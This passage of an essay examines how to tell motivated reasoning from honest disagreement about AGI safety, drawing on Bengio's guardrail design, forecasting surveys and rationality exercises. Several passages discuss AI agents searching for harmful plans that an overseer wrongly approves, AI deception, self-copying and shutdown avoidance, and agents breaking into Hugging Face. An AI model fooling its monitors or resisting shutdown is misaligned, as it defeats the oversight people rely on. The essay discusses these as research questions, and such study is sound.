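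Bengio himself points out that a clever agent could search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as Byrnes feared that LeCun's machine would search for errors in its own cost module. He agrees that no guardrail is safe from an opponent trained separately to beat it. He would train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail's answer is uncertain.

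Wiblin also doubted that a network could learn what a fact is from mathematics and computer programs and then apply the idea to psychology or politics. Bengio replied that where the network lacked information, it would give a probability far from 0 or 1, and the system would then probably refuse the request. That would be the right behaviour, but neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers in unfamiliar cases, which was the point of the smiley faces example. Only an experiment can show whether this network would avoid that error.

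Bengio says that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and that the new method should be about 99.999% safe from deceptive behaviour. That figure is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they all hold for a real system, which then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. If they don't hold, suppose it has a 10% chance of failing. The overall risk is:

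0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

This is 0.5%, or 500 times the risk he quotes, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the mathematics does not apply. He accepts that it won't apply to the first versions. The guarantee requires training a system from scratch, which LawZero cannot afford to do at full scale, so it also plans to adapt existing models. He expects those to be "probably fine". He would be unlikely to accept that assurance from Anthropic, though he is proposing the early versions as an extra check on other systems rather than as a complete solution.

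Yoshua Bengio has proposed tests that could count against his own design. LawZero would train small models on the same data with his method and with the standard one, to see whether his are more honest and equally capable. It would also retrain existing models with his method and measure whether they deceive people less as training goes on. Bengio told 80,000 Hours what he hoped to find, but not what result would make him abandon the design. He also said that everyone wants to feel good about their work, "including me", and that this will bias him.

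### Researchers who became less worried

Bengio is also the best-documented example of a researcher who became less worried on reflection. He had felt desperate three years before, but in January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he now saw a way to build AI without hidden goals. But by November he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had thought, after the Mythos model proved to be good at cyberattacks and AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. LawZero moved to shorter-term goals as a result.

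A critic who suspects motivated reasoning when a designer is reassured by his own design should suspect it in Bengio's case too, although Bengio spent months on the mathematics, which may be right. Garriga-Alonso's departure from AI safety is perhaps less open to this suspicion, since his optimism took away his reason for doing the work.

Researchers who became less worried about AGI are easy to overlook. Critics like to retell stories of designers who saw the danger, and a researcher who stops worrying has less reason to write about it. If ten researchers became more worried last year and ten became less worried, but only the first ten wrote essays, a reader would conclude that reflection makes researchers more worried.

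Researchers' accounts of why they changed their minds are also weak evidence of the cause. Bengio believes that love for his children and grandchild finally moved him, when argument alone had not. Suppose that 100 researchers, 80 of them parents, read Russell's book. Ten change their minds, including eight parents, all of whom might sincerely give the same explanation as Bengio. But 72 of the 90 who did not change their minds are also parents, so parents and non-parents changed at the same rate, 10%. Love may still have mattered to Bengio, but nobody could learn that by interviewing only the people who changed.

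Hibbard's emails and MIRI's 2020 statement are better evidence of what each was willing to give up, and when, because Hibbard and MIRI wrote them at the time and could not adjust them to fit what happened later. But to find out what changes AGI researchers' minds in general, somebody would have to record the beliefs and plans of a large group in advance, as McDiarmid did with psychologists, and go back to all of them after the next surprise.

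## How can one tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement?

Bengio says he ignored the arguments about AI risk because he wanted to feel good about his work. Few designers say this about themselves, so the claim usually comes from a critic, and the designer may reply that the critic has motives too. Both could be right about each other's motives without learning anything about the design.

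### When the cause of a belief counts against it

A debunking argument uses the cause of a belief as evidence that the belief is unreliable, but this alone can't show that the belief is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists tested the idea and found that it was right.

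The cause of a belief matters more when nothing else supports it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that his belief came only from the pill should stop trusting it, but he has not learned that Napoleon won. He needs to look it up, and will then find that his belief was true.

A designer who wants his design to work will usually have arguments that other people can examine. If they know he wants it to work, they can focus on welcome findings he accepted too quickly and unwelcome ones he never searched for.

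Most influences on belief are subtle, such as where a person studied. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen himself had studied at Oxford and accepted it. An AI researcher could notice a similar pattern at the laboratory where he did his doctorate.

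In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White asked what a person should conclude from such a discovery. He argued that it often matters less than it seems to, and that much of the worry comes from the fact that other sensible people disagree. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) proposed that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief in dispute. She rejected the stricter rule that people must find independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken, because someone who had to set aside everything their upbringing or training might have affected would have nothing left to reason with.

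Under Vavova's test, "he has spent ten years on it" is a weak objection without evidence that people in that position tend to be wrong. Suppose that 100 earlier designers were each 90% sure their systems would work, and only 60 of the systems did. A designer who now says 90% has an independent reason to lower his confidence towards 60%, unless he can explain why his case is different. Likewise, if 100 critics were each 90% sure that a system would fail, and only 60 of those systems did, the next critic should lower his confidence.

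### When equally informed people disagree

The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually good at this, but one makes each share $43 and the other makes it $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in his answer. Other philosophers reply that a friend who has done the sum correctly may keep more of his confidence. Either way, it would be circular for one friend to decide that the other is bad at arithmetic because he got a different answer. A critic makes the same mistake if his only evidence that a designer is rationalising is that the designer heard the objection and still rejects it.

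A designer and a critic could disagree for years and both be reasoning well. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann rules out such disagreement between two rational people who start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. But designers and critics rarely start with the same priors. One may think that new technologies usually turn out to be manageable, and the other that less intelligent species usually do badly when a more intelligent one arrives. They also cannot be certain that each other's stated estimates are honest.

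### Both sides make the charge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which people disagree about AI. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. Two language models separately extracted each guest's arguments about the effects of AI, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted every premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments.

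On existential risk, the models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, no one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then searched for the premises that clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root were settled:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
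|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So the guests talked a lot about facts but disagreed mostly about what will happen and why. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

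Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. The comparison of arguments is less reliable, because the two models placed a clash at exactly the same point only about 60% of the time. The paired speakers had often never met, and might have conceded points in a real conversation.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anybody's motives, and their results fit both honest disagreement and motivated reasoning. Honest people could easily disagree about forecasts and causes, but so could people guided by their wishes, since nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence today.

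Six of the guests argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety, partly because researchers find the risks unsettling and avoid thinking about them. One guest argued that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people in the room, that a cleverer machine threatens their status, and that their warnings about extinction come from this anxiety. The fact that more guests made the first charge doesn't show that it is better founded. The models also grouped complacency with denial, so some of the six may not have accused anyone of motivated reasoning.

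In a third version of the charge, some critics say that talk of extinction serves technology companies by attracting investment, giving their executives influence over regulation and distracting people from the harm that AI already does. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They also point out that many academics and others who don't share the companies' interests signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, so a hostile reader could dismiss the paper by appealing to motive, the same method it criticises.

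Accusing a company of greed also doesn't help us decide whether its claims about its AI are true, because greed can explain opposite claims equally well. If the company calls its AI dangerous, a cynic can say it is advertising the AI's power, and if it calls the AI safe, the cynic can say it is reassuring customers.

### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

Someone who has never encountered the arguments for worrying about AI probably won't worry about it, so there may be no need to look for a motive. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

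They rated how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of this term, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

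People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Differences on particular questions look larger. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

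Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and the survey included researchers who do so for a living. Even a few of them could skew the comparison. In an invented sample of 100 ordinary researchers, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and 40% of each group think the risks are overstated, so knowing the term makes no difference. Adding ten safety researchers, who all know the term and take the risks seriously, lowers that share to 8 out of 30, or 27%, among those who know the term and leaves it at 40% among those who don't.

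People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI.

The survey included an experiment that tests more directly whether sceptics simply have not heard the arguments. Each person rated the same statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Readers became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If sceptics simply had not heard the arguments, reading one should have changed their views more.

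It is weak evidence against the explanation, though. The reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

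### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave sceptics far more than five minutes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

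Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. For eight weeks they debated online, joined video calls with members of the other group and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

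| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics understood the case for concern. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The sceptics also expected AI to become very capable. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, while the concerned group gave 88%. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be high.

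The groups differed more about what would follow. The concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. But they gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm of some kind within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought that humanity's prospects would be grim once AI was much more capable than people.

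Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

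The sceptics' resistance to persuasion is partly a matter of arithmetic, even if it sounds like stubbornness. A rational person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that he would soon be at 1% or more, his estimate should already be at least 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%. To be consistent, he can put that chance at no more than 10%. His critics will find him almost immovable, whatever his motives, because he expects the evidence that would change his mind to be rare.

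The study is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation for this disagreement, at least among people willing to spend weeks on it. It is much weaker evidence about motive, because the researchers did not vary what anyone stood to gain. They also chose participants who disagreed strongly, and they raise motivated reasoning only as a possibility. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. They may have expected their peers to have good reasons, or they may have wanted to keep agreeing with them.

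The result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned a theory, but often came to a more detailed view of when it held.

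Most of the project's own questions will not have answers until 2030, but the sceptics came from a 2022 tournament, and 38 of its questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On that result alone, an observer who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI should now favour the experts by almost 4 to 1.

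The experts' advantage may not carry over to judging danger. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts had overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air by even more than superforecasters had, so perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be a field that moved fast. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

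### The case for stubbornness

So far it has seemed a fault to hold on to a belief for too long. But a field may need some members who do. Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Imagine ten researchers and two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 30% chance. If an approach is right, *n* researchers working on it will succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so each extra person helps less than the one before. If all ten follow the evidence and choose A, the chance of success is:

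0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 68%

If four of them work on B instead, it is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 85%

The field does better when four of its members work on something that will probably fail. Kitcher pointed out that ambition could lead them to do so, because a researcher who wants to be famous may prefer the less crowded approach. Pride in an old idea could have the same effect. But self-deception isn't necessary, since a researcher can spend his career on the less crowded approach while believing that it has a 30% chance of success.

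In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman showed how a field can go wrong without such people. His example is stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused them, but a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers attributed ulcers to stomach acid instead. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were responsible.

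In Zollman's computer model, each researcher has an opinion about how often each of two methods succeeds. In every round, researchers use the method that seems better to them, see how well it works and share the result with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule. If the better method has a run of bad luck early on and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

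The model represents each opinion by two numbers, which work like remembered successes and failures. Suppose a method really succeeds 60% of the time and its rival is known to succeed 50% of the time. A flexible researcher starts with 3 successes and 2 failures in mind, and a stubborn one with 30 and 20, so both expect a success rate of 60%. They then see 3 successes in 10 trials:

flexible researcher: (3 + 3) / (5 + 10) = 40%

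stubborn researcher: (30 + 3) / (50 + 10) = 55%

The flexible researcher switches to the worse method. The stubborn one carries on and will probably see his results improve.

Zollman found that groups reached the right answer more often, but more slowly, if their members heard from only a few colleagues. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that this advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are almost equally good. Zollman also found that well-connected groups did well if their members started with strong opinions. But when researchers with strong opinions heard from few colleagues, the group could go on disagreeing for far too long. In his model, stubborn researchers help only if they see each other's evidence and eventually give way to it.

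Neural networks are the best-known example in AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks, and many researchers lost interest. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were among those who worked on networks through long periods when most of the field preferred other methods. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems developed from this approach.

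People remember the neural network researchers because they were right. Douglas Lenat was comparably determined. He began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as millions of logical statements, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023, but it did not lead to general intelligence. An observer in 1995 would have had trouble telling from their persistence which of these researchers would succeed. Persistence is no better a guide today. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all persisted with neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun rejects such warnings.

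### When one failure could harm everyone

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, a failed attempt does little harm and everybody learns something from it. A neural network that misread handwriting in the 1990s did no lasting damage. If a flawed AGI design could cause a catastrophe, a stubborn designer would be risking other people's lives as well as his own career.

The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose five laboratories are considering the same unsafe design, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic judge decides for everyone. Honest errors are enough to cause it, even if none of the laboratories is reasoning badly.

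*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder allows for that and bids less. A designer could make a similar allowance. Say that he thought a design equally likely to be safe or unsafe before he studied it, and that laboratories like his judge such things correctly 70% of the time. After judging it safe he should be 70% confident. If he then learns that four equally good laboratories have independently judged it unsafe, the odds become:

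7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.08

His confidence should fall to about 7%. It should fall less if the four laboratories share a mistaken theory, or if they turned the design down because it was too expensive.

This still leaves room for stubborn researchers. The benefits that Kitcher and Zollman describe come from people continuing to work on unpopular ideas and publishing what they find. A designer could keep studying his approach for twenty years and still agree not to build a powerful version against the judgment of most qualified people. Research becomes harder to separate from building when the next experiment requires training a very capable system. The same reasoning supports letting unpopular critics study unlikely dangers, since their work takes few resources and might turn out to matter. It would not justify a single critic blocking a useful technology on his own, since delay can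 also lead to deaths.

### Signs an observer could check

An observer can check whether someone treats welcome and unwelcome evidence alike, even though the person's motives are hidden. One way is to describe a planned test to a designer and ask how each possible result would change his confidence. Suppose he is 80% sure that his design is safe, thinks it has a 60% chance of passing, and says that a pass would make him 90% sure. A failure must then lower his confidence to 65%, because 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 65 = 80. If he says that a failure wouldn't change his confidence, his estimates are inconsistent in a way that favours his design.

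The same arithmetic applies to a critic who says that a pass would prove nothing. Suppose he is 90% sure that the design is flawed, and a failure would make him 99% sure. He can consistently say that a pass means very little only if he expects nearly every prototype to pass. If he puts the chance of a pass at 95%, a pass should lower his confidence to 89.5%. If he puts the chance at 50%, a pass should lower his confidence to 81%.

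Confidence that does not fall after someone loses an argument can also be a sign of motivated reasoning. Suppose a designer says his system is safe because people can always switch it off, then accepts that this might not work. If he immediately gives a different reason and is exactly as confident as before, the first reason was probably not supporting his belief. Likewise, a critic who predicted a disaster by a certain year should become less confident if the year passes without one. Either of them could have had several good reasons from the start, so unchanged confidence is stronger evidence if he had listed his reasons beforehand and said how much each one mattered.

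A change of opinion may also be a sign of motivated reasoning if it coincides with a change of interests. A researcher might decide that a company's approach is safe soon after joining it, or become alarmed soon after moving to an organisation that campaigns about AI risk. But people also change jobs because they have changed their minds, so it helps to check what the researcher wrote before looking for a new job.

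A person who can't state his opponent's argument in terms the opponent would accept probably hasn't considered it fairly. Being able to state it proves much less, since both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did so and still disagreed.

In 2023 both groups in that project recorded how likely they thought various events were before 2030, and how much each event would change their estimate of the risk. The concerned participants said they would be less worried if nobody had found an AI by then that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the sceptics said they would be more worried if somebody had. In 2030 observers will be able to compare the participants' views with the changes they predicted.

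## What does the rationality literature advise, and does the advice work?

Many of the people who first argued about AI risk online also wrote about how to notice one's own mistakes. Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on the subject, now known as the Sequences. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit, later taught related methods in workshops. The methods are mostly meant for examining one's own beliefs, so they can only help a designer who is willing to doubt their design.

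Suppose a designer named Ruth has spent eight years on an AGI design in which one network proposes plans and a second network, the overseer, blocks any plan that would harm people. She is 70% confident that the design is safe. A critic says that a capable enough planner will find harmful plans that the overseer approves. Ruth has an answer to this, but it has begun to bother her.

### Finding the real reason

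In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes carry imperfect signs of which one it is, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of one box hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that this box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in its favour. Everything he lists may be true, but he would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so his conclusion is evidence only of who hired him. A curious inquirer looks at all the signs before writing a conclusion.

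Suppose each sign has a likelihood ratio of 2. If only six signs existed, all independent and all pointing to the same box, they would move the reader from even odds to 64 to 1. But if the arguer could have found six such signs for either box, hearing his six should leave the reader at even odds.

Ruth therefore looks up when she first wrote that the overseer makes her design safe. She wrote it in a grant application two years before she tested an overseer, and the reasons in her papers came later. They may still be good reasons, but she can't treat her list of them as a fair sample of the evidence. She makes a new list of every finding that could have gone either way, including those she has never cited. *Against the Bottom Line* adds that everybody picks a conclusion by some method, such as physics, a Ouija board or a mother's advice, and that what matters is how well the method usually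 works. Ruth could ask how often safety claims in grant applications turn out to be right.

She has also been telling colleagues that the critic has never built a system like hers. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that before making such an objection, people ask themselves whether they would accept the argument if it no longer applied. If she would still reject the argument from a critic who had built such a system, his inexperience is not her real reason, and he would waste his time answering that objection. Yudkowsky had in mind people who dismissed his views on AI on the grounds that he had no doctorate. He suspected most of them would still have disagreed if he had earned one.

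The question can mislead someone who has several good reasons. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues starts at even odds and has three independent reasons to think a design safe, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. His odds are then 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If he lost one reason, they would fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. Because he would still think the design safe, he might wrongly conclude that the lost reason had never mattered. A better question is how far his confidence would fall.

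### Preparing to be wrong

Ruth may be unable to think about the critic's argument for long without starting to refute it. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky recommends first planning in detail what to do if a frightening idea is true, and only then asking whether it is. In his example, someone who fears losing their job works out how long their savings would last and what other jobs are available, and can then judge the chance of being laid off more fairly.

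So Ruth spends an evening imagining that the overseer fails. Her grant has 14 months left, and its terms allow her to change her methods. Other researchers could use the tools she built to search for dangerous plans. One of her students would need a new thesis topic, and she would have an awkward conversation with two funders. None of this is evidence about the overseer, so she should still be 70% confident. But she may find it easier to look at the evidence.

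Yudkowsky says the exercise takes some honesty, because she has to admit which ideas scare her and resist listing reasons why the premise is false. Planning a retreat also doesn't guarantee that she will use it, and his own 2001 contingency plan did little at first to change his strategy.

Yudkowsky proposed a more strenuous method in *Crisis of Faith* (2008) for beliefs that ordinary doubt may not shift. The essay lists five warning signs of such a belief: the person has held it for a long time, knows the usual arguments against it and the usual replies, has invested money, time or public statements in it, has strong feelings about it, and has made it part of who they are. All five apply to Ruth, but Yudkowsky says they also apply to Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution, so they don't show that she is wrong.

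The exercise takes several hours. Ruth rests the day before, finds a quiet room and puts aside the arguments she has used in public. She starts with the objection that hurts most, although she would rather start with one she can answer. She imagines what a sceptic would say to her reply, and then to her reply to that. She pictures a world in which her design is unsafe, as the best sceptic would want her to picture it. She doesn't look for a solution until she has described the problem fully.

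An effort like this could also make Ruth overcorrect. If she admires people who give up cherished beliefs, she may feel that the exercise has worked only if she gives up hers. Yudkowsky wants a doubt that would destroy a belief only if it were false, but he gives Ruth no way to tell whether she has achieved it. A few hours may also be far too little time to reconsider eight years of work.

### Changing places

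Julia Galef, who co-founded CFAR, collected gentler exercises in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Her title contrasts a soldier, who defends a position, with a scout, who wants an accurate map. In her outsider test, Ruth imagines that someone else has just taken over the project and asks what that person would do. Galef's example is Intel in 1985, when it was losing money on memory chips. Andy Grove asked Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do. Moore said he would get out of memory chips, and they decided to do that themselves.

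Galef also has a test for selective scepticism. Ruth takes a study she has just criticised, imagines that the same methods had produced a result in her favour, and asks herself whether she would still complain about the small sample.

Another exercise turns a feeling of confidence into a number. Suppose Ruth says she is 95% sure that her overseer will survive an attack by an outside team in June. She imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. She wins the first if the overseer survives, and the second if she draws a winning ball from a box in which 95 of the 100 balls win. If she would rather draw a ball, she is less than 95% sure. She can then change the number of winning balls until she has no preference, and that number is her confidence as a percentage.

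### Double crux

Ruth can do all of this alone, but double crux, a technique CFAR developed, needs the critic as well. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their view on the original question. Each person looks for their own cruxes, and then they look for one they share. They try to settle the shared crux instead of arguing about the original question.

Suppose Ruth is 70% confident that the design is safe and the critic is 30% confident. They discover that they agree about a good deal. Both think the design is 90% likely to be safe if the overseer can withstand a determined search for plans that fool it, and 10% likely if it cannot. They disagree only about whether it can, which Ruth thinks 75% likely and the critic 25%:

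Ruth: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

critic: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If they could settle that question for certain, both would end at 90% or both at 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project found that real disagreements are rarely this simple.

### What a test can do

Ruth and the critic can't settle the question for certain, but they agree on a test in which an outside team has a month to find harmful plans that the overseer approves. Ruth thinks the overseer is as likely to pass as to fail, and says that a pass would raise her confidence that the design is safe from 70% to 85%. This commits her to a figure for failure too, because her possible later estimates must average out to her present one:

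P(safe) = P(pass) × P(safe if it passes) + P(fail) × P(safe if it fails)

0.70 = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55

A failure must therefore lower her confidence to 55%. Rationality writers call this rule conservation of expected evidence.

Now suppose Ruth says that a failure would also reassure her a little, raising her to 75%, because it would show that the overseer's weaknesses are easy to find and fix. Her average confidence after the test would then be 80%, so she would know before it started that she was going to become more confident. A designer who is reassured by both results is not learning from the test. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee complained of the same reasoning in witch trials, where the court took either fear or a lack of fear in an accused woman as proof of guilt.

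Ruth's figures, including the rise from 70% to 85% after a pass, imply that she expects about 61% of safe designs and 25% of unsafe ones to pass the test. She can check the 25% by building some overseers with deliberate flaws and seeing what share of them the team fails to catch.

Critics have to follow the same rule. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* discusses a remark by Yudkowsky that seems to break it. He said that after learning more about a subject, he had sometimes realised he should have been able to predict that almost any specific fact would move his opinion the same way. He was describing a mistake he had noticed afterwards, since anyone who can predict such a change of opinion should make it at once. A critic who expects every new fact about Ruth's design to make him more pessimistic should either become more pessimistic now or stop expecting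 that.

The rule only makes Ruth's beliefs consistent. She could follow it and still learn almost nothing if she chose a test she is almost sure her design will pass.

### What researchers have tested

Psychologists tested an exercise similar to Galef's on selective scepticism long before her book. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. Students asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible were as biased as ever. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This removed the bias from their ratings, and they no longer said the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme.

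So asking Ruth to be fair probably does little good, but asking her a specific question may help. As in the original experiment, though, balanced ratings are not necessarily closer to the truth.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people questions with known answers, the dates of historical events. They told some people to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was about 4% more accurate than the first guess. Averaging gained almost nothing for people who simply guessed twice. Averaging a guess with a stranger's helped more than either method. Ruth may therefore gain more from asking a colleague for an independent estimate than from arguing with herself.

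Considering the opposite is part of a wider habit that the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for reasons why one's present view could be wrong and weighing them fairly. Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers (2013) found that people who endorsed this habit in a questionnaire searched longer for information and made more accurate estimates. This correlation doesn't show that Ruth would reason better if she took up the habit. The results on contested topics are mixed. Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin (2016) found that conservatives and liberals who scored high on open-minded thinking disagreed with each other more about climate change than those who scored lower, but a later survey by Neil Stenhouse and colleagues did not find this.

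The best evidence that training works comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which people forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly chose some of them for training that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. According to Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than those without training in each of the four years.

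The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always gives 72%, and is right 72% of the time, averages about 0.20. To lower that by 10%, they would have to be right about 76% of the time, which is a good result for an hour's work. But the volunteers usually had no stake in the answer and often learned it within months. Ruth has a large stake, and she may not learn the answer until her system is powerful.

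Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a computer game and a video designed to reduce biases more generally. The game reduced the biases they measured by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months later. The video reduced them by at least 19% both times. But the tests were quite similar to the training, so people may have learned to do well on that kind of test.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore measured bias when students weren't expecting it. They gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up soon after take-off in 1986. Students who had already done the training were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which a one-sided reading of the data favoured. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, not a random draw. Of these studies,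 this is perhaps the closest to Ruth's position, but the students had not spent eight years building what they were judging.

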